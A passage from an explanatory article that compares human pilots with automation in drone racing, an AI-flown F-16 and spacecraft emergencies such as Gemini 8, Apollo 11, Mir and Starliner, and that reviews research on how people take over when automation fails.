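| Hangar | Kim | 5.80 s | 5.05 s | 63 | 2 |
| Hangar | Drone | 6.02 s | 5.92 s | 45 | 4 |

The drone's average lap was slightly faster than Kim's on the track where its developers had worked, though it flew only six laps there, and slightly slower in the hangar. Kim's best lap was much faster than the drone's on both tracks. But the drone was more consistent. In the hangar, its lap times typically varied by 0.06 seconds and Kim's by 0.40. Whether the drone beats a human depends heavily on the pilot, since two other professionals took about 40 and 60 per cent longer per lap than Kim on the first track.

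The software in these tests was mostly conventional. Neural networks found the gates in the camera images, but an optimiser planned the path in advance and a conventional controller followed it. A machine can therefore race at this level without a learned controller. However, Kaufmann and colleagues found that none of the traditional methods they tested matched Swift's lap times.

The machine's largest advantage came in a test that gave it much better information. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, raced their drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, who won none of the nine races. In the one-against-one races, the learned policy finished every time, while he completed 53 per cent of the course on average before crashing. But external cameras measured the drones' motion for the policy,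 which also received the relative position and speed of every rival. Schaepper had only the view through his goggles. He completed all ten time trials when flying alone, so the crashes probably came from the risks he took to catch up.

### Recovering from a knock

Human pilots do better after a collision. Kaufmann and colleagues write that people can crash at full speed and carry on if the drone still works, but that Swift was not trained to recover. In Bosello and colleagues' hangar races, Kim's drone and the autonomous drone collided three times. The autonomous drone crashed each time, but Kim recovered twice. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the Abu Dhabi team, made the same point after Kim's win in January 2026: "The privilege that he has is that he can recover." She also explained that unfamiliar lighting can disrupt the drone's camera and that air from a nearby drone can disturb its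 sensors (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*).

Engineers can train a machine for some of this. Geles and colleagues trained their policy against a varied set of simulated rivals, including older versions of itself, and simulated the turbulent air below each drone. In simulated races, it crashed about half as often as policies trained alone. Those solo policies all chose the same fast line, and in four-drone races they had an 85 per cent chance of colliding at the first gate. The study measured only how well the drones avoided collisions, which is a different skill from recovering after one.

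### AI in a fighter jet

The US Air Force has tested AI against human pilots in full-sized aircraft, using the X-62A, an F-16 fighter modified so that experimental software can fly it with safety pilots on board. The software came from Air Combat Evolution, a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The programme began in simulation, where AI agents won all five dogfights against human pilots. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that engineers had not yet trained those agents to follow safety rules. Ignoring such rules gives a pilot more options, so the five wins are not a fair measure of skill.

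In 2023 an AI flew the X-62A against a human-piloted F-16 over California, in what DARPA's *ACE* calls the first such tests in the air. The team made 21 test flights at Edwards Air Force Base, which reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of software along the way. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (600 metres) of each other. The safety pilots never had to take over, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*, but the Air Force did not disclose who won.

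SlashGear's *A Human Pilot Battled An AI-Controlled F-16 In A Real Dogfight* reports that the Air Force rated the AI about even with the human pilot. Outsiders can't check that rating without scores or a description of the rules. The safety pilots' record is better evidence because it shows that software can fly violent manoeuvres near another aircraft without a person having to intervene. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a later test programme, in April 2026, that linked an infrared search sensor to AI control of the aircraft.

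### Known gates and a fixed goal

In the drone races, the machines had a map of the course. Bosello and colleagues surveyed the gates to within a few centimetres and retrained the vision software on pictures of the hangar. The Delft drone's vision software relied on the gates being rectangular. Bahnam and colleagues point out that a human can fly through a gate of another shape with no extra training.

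A routine docking is rather like a race on a mapped course, because engineers know the shape and position of the docking port years in advance. Tests on mapped courses are therefore good evidence of how well people and machines handle routine dockings, but poor evidence of how well they would approach a damaged, tumbling station or land at a site that nobody has photographed closely.

The sensors on the Delft team's drone mostly worked too, but the camera and accelerometer sometimes produced bad data. Interference from a cable corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the camera images on ten flights. The drone could complete the course with half its images corrupted. On the flight with 75 per cent corrupted, it flew more than 25 metres without a usable image and passed one gate, then hit the next. Hard turns also pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 times gravity, and the false readings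 caused two crashes. The engineers then programmed the drone to replace impossible readings with values calculated from a model of its flight, and it completed the next three flights.

So software can handle a bad sensor once somebody has understood the fault. The Delft team could crash a drone, study the recording and try again, but a crew that meets a new fault in flight may have only one chance. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2019) suggests that people may be good at noticing unusual faults, and autopilots at responding quickly. The races don't test this, because the human pilots had no unfamiliar faults to diagnose.

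A race also has a fixed goal. Swift always flew for the fastest time, even when it was well ahead, while the human pilots could slow down to protect a lead. Neither Swift nor the pilots had to decide whether to abandon the race, which is often the most important decision in a docking. Racing also rewards more risk than any crew would accept. The most reliable Delft network completed 88 per cent of its 43 flights, which would be too few for a capsule carrying people, though most of the mishaps came from hardware or from work still in development.

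### Landings and dockings by hand

Contests like these are much harder to find for docking or landing on the Moon. The astronauts who docked a simulated Orion, for example, were helping engineers judge its hand controls, not competing with its autopilot. On real flights, both machines and people have failed, as the automatic system did on Soyuz 15 and the crew did on Soyuz 25.

The Space Shuttle provides a larger set of measurements, because its crews flew every touchdown by hand. All the landings succeeded, but according to *Vibrotactile Feedback Improves Manual Control of Tilt After Spaceflight*, 20 of the first 100 touchdowns were faster than acceptable, and six of those were fast enough to risk damaging the tyres. The pilots were some of the best trained in the world and had practised the landing many times. Software might have been more consistent, as it was in the drone races, but Buran's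 single automatic landing is too little evidence to judge by.

Fuel use in a Moon landing depends partly on how long the lander hovers. Each second of hovering takes as much fuel as changing the lander's speed by 1.6 metres per second, so an extra minute spent looking for clear ground takes as much as a change of nearly 100 metres per second. This is true whether a commander or software is flying. A computer saves fuel if it can find a safe spot sooner, or if it can plan an efficient path to a spot that somebody has already chosen.

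### What weightlessness does to a pilot

Some of the poor Shuttle landings may have had a medical cause. The study of tilt control cites earlier work that linked the two fastest touchdowns to the pilot's momentary spatial disorientation. *Eye-Head Coordination in 31 Space Shuttle Astronauts during Visual Target Acquisition* adds that some commanders and pilots could not land to the desired standard after less than eight days in space, despite intensive simulator training. NASA expected longer flights to make the problem worse but still kept the automatic system only as an emergency backup.

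Pilots returning from orbit can misjudge how far their craft is tilting. Small organs in the inner ear respond when the head tilts, because gravity pulls on them from a new direction. They respond in much the same way when the body speeds up or slows down. In orbit, a tilt no longer changes their signal, so the brain learns to interpret the signal differently, and this new interpretation is wrong when gravity returns. A pilot who feels a lean of 15 degrees when the craft is leaning by 10 may correct too far, unless a window or an instrument shows the true angle.

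Experiments have measured these errors by tilting and moving astronauts before and after flight. In *Rocking or Rolling*, astronauts tested on landing day overestimated how far they were tilted to the side and felt they were moving farther than they had before the flight. After short missions, errors in judging a steady tilt went away within a day, but errors in judging changing motion lasted longer, especially for pitching forward and back.

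According to the study of tilt control, dust that hides the horizon could be a danger on Mars. The study argues that the pilot will have to level the craft by hand, because automatic systems judge the horizon poorly while a craft is speeding up or slowing down. This is a weak argument for a human pilot, since the inner ear also confuses tilt with acceleration, and weightlessness makes the confusion worse. A device that signalled tilt by vibrating against the skin helped the astronauts, but it needs a sensor that measures tilt, and an autopilot could use the same sensor.

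Long spaceflights can impair people's ability to operate vehicles as well as their balance. Moore, Dilda and colleagues (2019), in *Long-duration spaceflight adversely affects post-landing operator proficiency*, tested eight International Space Station astronauts in full-motion simulators and found that they performed worse after their flights. To help separate the effects of spaceflight from those of practice and tiredness, the researchers also tested 12 people who had stayed on the ground and nine whom they had kept short of sleep.

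Hand control also suffers. A review, *Are head-down tilt bedrest studies capturing the true nature of spaceflight-induced cognitive changes?*, describes tests in which astronauts put pegs into holes as fast as they could after about six months in space. In a group of eight, the weaker hand was significantly slower just after landing but back to normal four days later. In a group of 15, coordination between the two hands was still worse after four days but recovered within a month.

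These results probably matter little for docking, which crews do while still weightless and mainly by sight, but they matter more for landing. The Apollo commanders had been weightless for only about four days when they flew down to the Moon. A crew arriving at Mars would have been weightless for months, and a pilot would have to fly the descent while feeling gravity return, with no time to readapt.

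## What crews did at the controls in real emergencies

Races and simulators mostly measure how people fly a working craft. In an emergency, something has broken, and steering may be only a small part of the crew's job. Seven incidents between 1965 and 2024 are documented well enough to separate the steering from everything else people did.

### Voskhod 2 and Gemini 8

On 19 March 1965, the day after Alexei Leonov struggled to get back into Voskhod 2's airlock, the automatic system that should have pointed the ship for its braking burn failed. To leave orbit, a ship has to fire its engine against its direction of travel, and a burn in the wrong direction can raise the orbit instead. The commander, Pavel Belyayev, got permission from the ground to line the ship up by hand.

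Belyayev had to orient the ship by watching the Earth through an optical sight that neither man could use from his seat. Engineers had turned the seats by 90 degrees to fit the crew into a cabin designed for one, without moving the sight. Belyayev lay across the cabin while Leonov held him in place. Both men then had to get back into their seats to restore the ship's balance before the engine fired, and the burn started 46 seconds late. A ship in low orbit covers nearly eight kilometres a second, so the delay accounts for about 350 of the 386 kilometres by which they missed their landing site. They spent two nights in a snowy forest.

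When the automatic pointing system failed on Voskhod 2, the crew were the backup, and Belyayev pointed the spacecraft manually. A second automatic system could also have done this. Modern capsules carry spare sensors and can usually switch between them without help.

The fault on Gemini 8 was harder to find. On 16 March 1966 Neil Armstrong and David Scott made the first docking in space, with an uncrewed target craft called Agena. Less than half an hour later, in darkness and out of radio contact, Scott noticed from an instrument that the joined craft were rolling. Controllers had warned that the Agena might malfunction, so the crew turned off its control system. Armstrong steadied the two craft, but the rolling came back.

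Scott then saw that Gemini's thruster fuel had fallen to about 30 per cent, which suggested that the fault was in Gemini. Armstrong undocked, fearing that the strain would break the two craft apart. The spin got worse because one of Gemini's thrusters was stuck on, and without the Agena's mass the same push turned the capsule much faster. The capsule reached nearly one turn a second, and the men's vision began to blur.

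Armstrong shut down the main thrusters and stopped the spin with a separate set meant for re-entry, using about three-quarters of its fuel. Then he switched the main thrusters back on one at a time until he found the bad one. Mission rules required any crew that had used the re-entry thrusters to come home early, so the flight ended after less than 11 hours.

Stopping the spin took composure, but the calculation was simple, since the crew only had to fire thrusters against the rotation until it stopped. Finding a set of thrusters that still worked was harder. Nothing aboard Gemini, including its computer, checked whether the thrusters were firing as commanded. Software today can compare the measured rotation with the rotation its commands should have produced, and close a valve upstream of a stuck thruster within seconds. It would probably have done better than the crew, who suspected the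 wrong spacecraft for several minutes. But this works only if the designers foresaw the fault and fitted the valve.

### Apollo 11's alarms and boulders

Armstrong's next emergency, during the Moon landing of 20 July 1969, involved two separate problems. In the first, a radar that the lander did not need for its descent was sending meaningless signals to the computer, and counting them took up to 15 per cent of the computer's time. The computer ran out of room for new tasks and set off an alarm five times in under five minutes.

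Each time an alarm went off, the computer restarted itself, dropped the less important jobs and kept steering. Neither astronaut knew what the alarm code meant. In Houston, an engineer named Jack Garman had a handwritten list of alarm codes, because in a rehearsal earlier that month his colleague Steve Bales had called off a landing over an alarm that did not justify it. Garman and Bales judged that the landing could continue as long as the alarms did not come too often. The crew's role was to report the code and continue the landing.

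The second problem was that the automatic guidance was steering the lander toward a field of boulders beside a crater, and the lander had no sensor that could detect them. About 500 feet (150 metres) up, Armstrong switched to a semi-manual mode and flew on to smoother ground. He tilted the lander with a stick, and each click of a switch changed its rate of descent by one foot per second. The computer still worked the throttle and fired the thrusters, while Buzz Aldrin read out height and speed. They landed with less than a minute of fuel left.

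Armstrong took over the Apollo 11 landing because he could see boulders that the computer could not detect. The computer had recovered from its overload by itself, although people remember it as failing, and Armstrong could not have flown the semi-manual mode without it. A lander with a hazard-detecting laser could now find the boulders too. Nobody knows whether Apollo 11 would have survived an automatic landing among them, because a boulder might have tipped it over or it might have come down between two of them.

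### Two accidents that crews set off

On 25 June 1997 Vasily Tsibliyev, the commander of Russia's Mir space station, was steering a seven-tonne Progress cargo ship towards the station by remote control. The ship's automatic system, Kurs, had docked it without trouble in April. Russian managers wanted to know whether they could do without Kurs, which was expensive and came from a Ukrainian supplier. A manual test in March had gone wrong when the video picture failed, and engineers suspected interference from the Kurs radar. For the June test they turned the radar off, so Tsibliyev did not have its readings of distance and speed.

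Tsibliyev had to judge the ship's distance and closing speed from the size of the station on a screen, where it was hard to make out against the clouds below. The image grows each second by a fraction equal to the closing speed divided by the distance. At three metres per second, roughly the speed of the collision, it grows by 0.3 per cent a second from a kilometre away and 3 per cent a second from 100 metres. By the time the growth is obvious, the ship has little room left to brake. Tsibliyev's crewmates looked for the ship through the windows to measure its range with a hand-held laser, but they found it too late. The ship hit a solar panel and punctured a module called Spektr.

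The same crew then saved the station. Air was leaking out, and cables through Spektr's hatchway kept them from closing the hatch. They disconnected or cut the cables and sealed the module off, which also cut off the power from its solar panels. Mir was rotating, and its remaining panels were turning in and out of the sunlight. Michael Foale, the American aboard, held his thumb up to a window, timed the stars moving past it and gave controllers an estimate of the spin. They used his estimate to slow the station with its engines. Later, with the batteries drained, the crew used the thrusters of their docked Soyuz to turn the panels back towards the Sun.

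One could count the crew's sealing of the hatch and Foale's use of his thumb to estimate the station's spin as human saves, and the collision as a human error. But the planners had taken away the instrument Tsibliyev needed most, so the test mainly showed that a pilot without range data is a poor substitute for a working automatic system.

SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane for short tourist flights to the edge of space, broke up over California on 31 October 2014. Its tail could swing upwards to slow the craft on the way down, and a lock held the tail in place during the climb. The co-pilot, Michael Alsbury, was supposed to release the lock at 1.4 times the speed of sound, but he released it at about 0.8 times. Nobody commanded the tail to move, but at that speed the air pushed it up with more force than its actuators could resist, and the craft broke up within seconds. Alsbury died, and the pilot,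 Peter Siebold, came down by parachute and survived with injuries.

Alsbury had to do several tasks from memory in less than half a minute, under heavy vibration. The procedure also required the crew to abort if the lock was still closed at 1.8 times the speed of sound, which gave him a reason to worry about unlocking late. Nothing in the cockpit stopped him from unlocking too early. The US National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the builder, Scaled Composites, for not protecting the craft against a single human error. A device that kept the lock closed until the right moment would have prevented the accident without artificial intelligence, and Virgin Galactic fitted one to the next craft.

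### A wrong clock with nobody aboard

Starliner's first orbital test, on 20 December 2019, had no crew. The capsule was supposed to read the time from its rocket shortly before launch but read it too early, so its mission clock was wrong by 11 hours. The software therefore ran as if the capsule were at a different stage of the flight. NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that the guidance software could not determine when to make the burn to put the capsule into its proper orbit. The small thrusters fired far too often, and ten of them failed. Controllers tried to step in, but the radio link was unreliable, and by the time they got the capsule into a stable orbit it had too little propellant to reach the station. It landed safely two days later.

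Jim Bridenstine, then NASA's administrator, said that day that astronauts aboard could have taken over and might well have reached the station. This is plausible, because the burn was due about half an hour after launch, so a crew would have noticed that it had not happened and could have started it by hand. A second clock, or a check of the time against the capsule's actual position, could also have caught the mistake.

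The same flight had a second coding error, which a crew probably could not have caught. It affected the thruster firings that would move the service module, the section with the main engines, away from the crew cabin before re-entry, and it could have made the two collide. Astronauts would have noticed nothing wrong until the collision. Engineers on the ground found the error when they rechecked the code after the clock failure, and they sent up a correction before the landing.

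### Starliner's thrusters fail near the station

Starliner first carried people on 5 June 2024, with Butch Wilmore as commander and Suni Williams as pilot. They reached the International Space Station the next day, but during the approach the capsule began to lose the small thrusters at its rear.

Wilmore described the thruster losses in an interview with Ars Technica, which Fox News summarised. One thruster dropped out, then a second as Starliner got closer. Losing two would normally have ended the approach, but NASA waived the rule. After the fourth loss, Starliner no longer had control in six degrees of freedom. Wilmore understood how the computer in an F-18 fighter keeps the aircraft balanced when the pilot moves the stick, but he had never had a reason to ask how Starliner would stay balanced with thrusters missing.

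A fifth thruster failed. Wilmore has said that controllers had already recovered two of the others by then, and that he does not know what would have happened if all five had been out at the same time.

NASA's investigation report, released on 19 February 2026, describes how much control the capsule had lost. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, the capsule could not move forward, towards the station, and its control of pitch and yaw was weakened. It could not dock until some of the thrusters were working again.

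With too many of the rear thrusters lost, the remaining thrusters could not push the spacecraft forward in any combination. Wilmore's manual controls relied on the same thrusters as the autopilot, so piloting skill could not have restored forward thrust.

Waiting was not entirely safe either. Starliner was about 200 metres in front of the station, where a ship stays put without thrust only if it is at exactly the station's height and motionless relative to it. By the equations for motion near a station, a capsule five metres too low drifts about 190 metres farther ahead in one orbit. One moving away from the station at one centimetre per second first climbs, then falls back, and ends the orbit about 170 metres closer than it started. Wilmore said he was picturing the orbital mechanics and had begun to doubt that they could return to Earth.

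Starliner's commander flew by hand for about an hour during the approach, according to Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024). Manual flying was part of the test plan, not a response to an autopilot failure. In that article, published while he was still in orbit, he called the handling impressive even with five thrusters offline. In a later interview, he described the controls as sluggish and said it was not the same spacecraft as on the first day. The later description fits the investigators' findings better.

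### How the thrusters came back

Starliner's own software had switched the thrusters off. Steve Stich, who managed the programme for NASA, told reporters that the software disables a thruster when a reading goes out of limits, for example when thrust is lower than expected or builds up too slowly (SpaceNews). Ground teams fired the suspect thrusters one at a time to see whether they still worked. According to NASA's *Boeing’s Crew Flight Test on Starliner Docks to Station*, Wilmore and Williams flew the capsule by hand at the 200-metre hold point during these tests. Four of the five thrusters passed, and controllers put them back into service.

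The capsule had missed a docking opportunity at 12:15 p.m. Eastern time, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Boeing’s Starliner CFT Docks with ISS Despite Thruster Issues*, but it again had enough spare thrusters to meet the rules for an approach. The automatic system then flew the rest of the way, paused ten metres out for a last check and docked at 1:34 p.m. The capsule had to connect within five degrees of the right attitude and about four inches (ten centimetres) of the right position, and Wilmore said it came in right down the middle.

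Investigators concluded that the thrusters had most probably lost thrust because some of the oxidiser, the chemical that burns the fuel, had turned to vapour before it reached the engines, and because Teflon seals in the valves had bulged into the flow (SpaceQ, 2026). The software had therefore detected a real problem, contrary to the claim by Boeing's programme manager, Mark Nappi, that the thrusters had worked well and the software's limits were to blame. The investigators also listed the guidance software's demands as a probable cause, because its firing requests put mechanical strain on the valves. They found that manual piloting did not specifically contribute to the shutdowns.

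Controllers had little data to work from. According to New Space Economy, a website that summarises the report, some thruster firings lasted only five milliseconds, while the radio data recorded chamber pressure much less often than that. Short firings could therefore be missing from the data. After the earlier test flights, engineers had taken similar failures for bad sensor readings.

### Going on or backing away

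The investigators supported the decision to continue the docking, although stopping is usually the safe choice and the flight rules called for it once the second thruster had failed. The Space Review quotes their view that backing off to try again, or heading straight home, could have made the thruster problems worse and carried a "higher risk to loss of life". The crew could shelter on the station, while retreating would have required more firing of the failing thrusters.

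An autopilot that followed the written rule would have broken off the approach. The decision to continue is the best evidence for human judgment in the incident, but most of that judgment came from mission control. Wilmore and Williams reported what they felt and saw, kept the capsule steady and agreed with the plan. Williams remembered that they both wondered what would happen if they lost contact with the ground, which had to send the commands. Without that link, a person or a computer aboard would have needed to diagnose the thrusters.

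Software could have done parts of this job. Engineers could program a capsule to hold its position, let a suspect thruster cool, test it and put it back into service if it produces enough thrust. They could also have the computer compare the risks of going on and retreating, instead of applying a fixed limit. But that comparison depends on knowing why the thrusters are failing. The engineers did not know this on the day, and Aerospace America reported in February 2026 that the root cause was still unknown. A computer programmed with the same mistaken assumptions about the thrusters could have made the wrong choice.

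In May 2022, an uncrewed Starliner docked with the station automatically even though three of its rear thrusters had failed. SpaceNews reports that they were in the same part of the capsule as the ones that failed in 2024. The 2022 capsule lost fewer thrusters than Wilmore's did, so its flight does not show whether software could have managed in 2024, but it does weaken the idea that only a pilot could get a damaged Starliner to the station.

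### The empty capsule comes home

After deliberating through the summer of 2024, NASA decided to bring Starliner back without Wilmore and Williams. It undocked on 6 September. Because nobody aboard could take manual control, controllers had it make a strong "breakout burn" to get clear of the station quickly. According to Fortune (2024), this would have been unnecessary with a crew. So NASA treated the crew as a backup for this stage of the flight, though it could replace them with a different manoeuvre.

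The capsule landed on target in New Mexico. Controllers had disabled the software that shuts off malfunctioning thrusters, according to The Space Review, and two thrusters ran hotter than expected but kept working. The crew cabin has its own thrusters for re-entry, and one of them failed during the descent. Only one other thruster could do the same job, and the report says that losing that one too "would have resulted in a loss of crew" had anyone been aboard.

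Automation brought Starliner home, and Wilmore and Williams would have survived in it. That doesn't prove that leaving them behind was a mistake, because a safe landing with one thruster to spare is partly luck. The same caution applies to the docking in June. After the landing, Stich said that NASA had based its decision on what it knew at the time. The astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

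### How NASA recorded it

Just after the docking, Nappi called the thruster and helium problems "pretty small, really, issues to deal with". NASA didn't declare a mishap during the flight or soon after it, but in February 2026 it classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, citing the lost manoeuvrability and the cost. Amit Kshatriya, the agency's associate administrator, said, "We almost did have a really terrible day" (Wall, 2026).

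The two fatal Shuttle accidents were also Type A mishaps, but the category includes any unexpected departure from controlled flight and any mishap that costs at least two million dollars. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that Starliner's problems cost about 100 times that amount, and that NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said he was not comparing the flight with the Shuttle disasters.

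Isaacman praised the crew and controllers, who improvised for about an hour on 6 June to recover the capsule. He was much harsher about the people whose poor decisions over several years had let it fly. Tests before the 2019 mission had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their approved limits, and NASA accepted the risk without resolving it. The investigators interviewed 66 people and traced the trouble to NASA's hands-off contract, weak systems engineering at Boeing and NASA's strong wish for two companies that could carry crews. Some engineers felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe.

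### Who did what

In these incidents, the person at the controls often neither found the fault nor decided what to do about it. The table leaves out SpaceShipTwo because the craft broke up before anyone could respond.

| Emergency | Who steered | Who found the fault | Who decided whether to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voskhod 2, 1965 | Crew | Crew and ground | Ground, at the crew's request |
| Gemini 8, 1966 | Crew | Crew | Crew, then mission rules |
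| Apollo 11, 1969 | Computer, then crew and computer | Ground (alarms), crew (boulders) | Ground (alarms), crew (landing site) |
| Mir, after the collision | Ground, then crew | Crew | Crew and ground |
| Starliner, 2019 | Computer and ground | Ground | Ground |
| Starliner, 2024 | Crew, then computer | Computer and ground | Ground |

Manual steering mattered most on Voskhod 2, Gemini 8 and Apollo 11, all in the 1960s, when spacecraft had few spare sensors and could not detect boulders. Ordinary software could now do all of that steering. It still could not seal Mir's punctured module, because that job required manual work and a decision about which cables the station could do without. The decision to break Starliner's flight rule is also hard to automate, but engineers on the ground made it, and they could have done the same for an empty capsule.

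The crews of Apollo 11 and Starliner could get help from specialists by radio. Gemini 8 was out of radio range for much of its emergency, so Armstrong and Scott had to find the fault themselves, as a crew near Mars would.

### Why saves are easy to count

Lists of saves like these are a poor measure of how much pilots help, because films and books are more likely to cover a crew that recovers a spinning capsule than a computer that corrects its own fault. In August 2024, while Starliner's crew waited in orbit, a Northrop Grumman cargo ship on its way to the station cancelled an engine burn because a pressure reading was slightly low. Engineers decided that the reading was acceptable and planned new burns, and the ship arrived on schedule. The Space Review cited it as an example of a problem that hardly anyone noticed. Apollo 11's computer recovered by restarting itself five times during the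 descent to the Moon, but accounts of the landing usually treat those restarts as trouble that Armstrong overcame.

Automatic rescues sometimes make headlines, but they don't make the crews famous. In October 2018 a Soyuz rocket broke up two minutes after launch, and the escape system pulled the capsule clear without any action by its two passengers.

The sums also need the accidents that people cause. Let f be the share of flights on which the automation fails dangerously, s the share of those failures that a pilot rescues, and h the share of flights on which a pilot causes a disaster that the automation would have avoided. Having a pilot makes flying safer only if

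f × s > h

Suppose that the automation fails on ten flights in a thousand and the pilot rescues nine of them, all of which become famous. If pilots also wreck ten flights in the same thousand by intervening badly, the crews would have been safer without manual controls. There have been too few crewed flights to estimate these rates well, and the rate of harmful interventions depends on whether the pilot flies every approach or steps in only when something breaks.

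Even when a crew member saves a spacecraft by taking over, investigators can rarely tell whether the automation would have saved it too. They could replay the recorded fault in a simulator with the computer in control, but a simulator reproduces only what its builders understand, and nobody properly understood Starliner's thrusters before June 2024.

Records can also understate the role people played. If NASA had left the 2024 flight unclassified, its mishap database would have had no formal entry for an emergency that people helped to resolve. Crews and controllers, like computers, have presumably corrected many smaller faults that no one wrote up.

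Starliner, the capsule Wilmore flew, is due to take cargo to the station on its next flight in January 2027, with no pilot aboard, according to Emily B (2026) in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*. Software and ground controllers will have to handle any thruster trouble on the way in. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026) reports that astronauts will not fly in Starliner before 2028 because the safety redesigns will take months or years to finish.

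## Taking over when the automation fails

On a routine flight, the commander of a modern capsule mostly watches screens. The usual reason for keeping a pilot aboard is that the computer may fail. The pilot then has to notice the failure, understand it and correct it before the craft runs out of altitude or fuel, perhaps after months of hardly touching the controls.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) made the best-known objection to this arrangement in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants. She pointed out that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator therefore has to handle the hardest cases without practice, because the machine does everything else.

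According to Bainbridge, an experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few changes, while a beginner makes the output swing above and below the target. An experienced operator who has only watched the plant for a long time may control it no better than a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something is wrong with the plant, which requires more skill than ordinary operation.

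People who take over suddenly also lack a feel for what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

People are also not good at monitoring automation. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. Making them write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Nobody can check the computer's decisions as it makes them either, because it processes more information than a person can, and does so faster.

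Her final irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. For example, astronauts whose capsule always docks itself successfully get no experience of docking it themselves.

### What watching does to a pilot

Bainbridge was making an argument, and later experiments support some parts of it better than others.

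Pilots have situation awareness when they know what the craft is doing and can tell what it will do next. In *Lunar landing*, an MIT thesis, Hainley (2011) measured how this awareness changes when an autopilot hands over control. Thirteen people with flight-simulator experience each flew 24 simulated approaches to the Moon that began on autopilot and then switched to one of three manual modes. During each approach, they called out their height, fuel and location. The subjects kept track of the lander reasonably well on autopilot, but after the switch their callouts became significantly less accurate and they took longer to respond to a second task. All of them rated their workload lowest before the switch and highest during it.

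Complacency means checking a reliable machine too seldom. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do two flying tasks by hand while an automatic system checked for faults, some of which it missed. People caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. People with no other tasks caught nearly all of them, so complacency seems to depend on being busy as well as on trust.

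Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice in place of other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some students in a simple flight simulator a computer aid that pointed out events needing a response. When the aid failed to point out an event, these students responded 59 per cent of the time. Students who had the same gauges but no aid responded 97 per cent of the time.

The evidence on skill fade partly contradicts Bainbridge. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying held up fairly well even when they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the mental side of flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

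Flying by hand to stay alert does not reliably help pilots notice faults. Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, gave 20 professional pilots two slowly developing problems in a simulated twin-engine aircraft, once on autopilot and once by hand.

| Problem | Average time to notice on autopilot | Average time to notice by hand |
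|---|---|---|
| One engine gradually loses power | 20.4 s | 20.8 s |
| Ice builds up | 77.7 s | 69.8 s |

The eight-second gap for the ice could be due to chance. On autopilot, most pilots spotted the failing engine on a gauge, probably because they had attention to spare. The ice did not show on any gauge, and with the autopilot on, eight of the 20 pilots noticed it only when the aircraft began to stall. Two noticed it that late when flying by hand, apparently because they had been correcting for the ice without realising it.

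How often faults occur may matter more. *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, by Marquez and Ramirez, describes an experiment in which ten pilots each completed 32 lunar descents in a moving NASA simulator. In some runs a thruster stuck on or the radar became noisy, and the pilots had to report which. Five pilots had a fault in three-quarters of their runs, and they diagnosed 93 per cent of the faults correctly with the autopilot flying and 92 per cent when flying by hand. The other five had a fault in only a quarter of their runs, and they diagnosed 83 per cent with the autopilot and 78 per cent by hand. The effect of rarity was barely statistically significant, and the second group met only 40 faults in all. But a fault in a quarter of runs is still far more than any crew would accept on real flights, where pilots would also have to consider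 more than two possible faults.

The second group also reported a fault in 12 per cent of the autopilot runs that had none. At that rate, if only one landing in a hundred had a real fault, they would make about 12 false reports for every real fault. Each false report could lead to a needless takeover or abort.

### Twenty seconds above the Moon

A takeover has four parts, and it works only if they fit into the time left:

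t_notice + t_diagnose + t_decide + t_act ≤ t_left

A lander 100 metres above the Moon, coming down at 5 metres per second, will touch down in 20 seconds. The pilot usually has less time than that to think, because the correction takes time too. If the engine can push with twice the lander's lunar weight, full thrust slows the descent by 1.6 metres per second every second.

- If the only problem is that the autopilot will not slow down for touchdown, braking takes the last 7.7 metres. The pilot can wait about 18 seconds.
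- If there are boulders below and the nearest clear ground is 30 metres to one side, the pilot can tilt the lander 20 degrees towards it and then 20 degrees back to stop. That takes 14 seconds, which leaves 6.
- If the engine cuts out, the lander speeds up and hits the ground in about 8 seconds. To stop in time, a backup engine has to reach full thrust within 5.

The pilots in the Dutch aircraft simulator took an average of 20 seconds to notice the failing engine. Their fastest time with the autopilot on was 9 seconds, soon enough for only the first of these three problems. The comparison is somewhat unfair to pilots because that engine failed gradually and without an alarm. A good alarm can cut the time to notice a failure to a second or two, but it may not identify the problem.

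Marquez and Ramirez's lunar runs give a rough idea of how long diagnosis takes. The faults appeared 20 to 35 seconds before the end of each autopilot run. In that time, trained pilots who expected one of two faults still missed or misdiagnosed between 7 and 17 per cent of them.

*Experiments and a model of pilot system failure detection* (Kaderka, 2014), another MIT thesis, helps to explain the delay. Eye-tracking of 12 pilots in a lunar-landing simulator suggested that they first notice a reading that conflicts with what they expect, then keep looking at that instrument to confirm it before they report a fault. In a separate experiment with 14 pilots, detection time depended on the type of fault and how many axes the pilot was controlling by hand. Feeling the simulator move made no difference, even for faults that jolted the lander.

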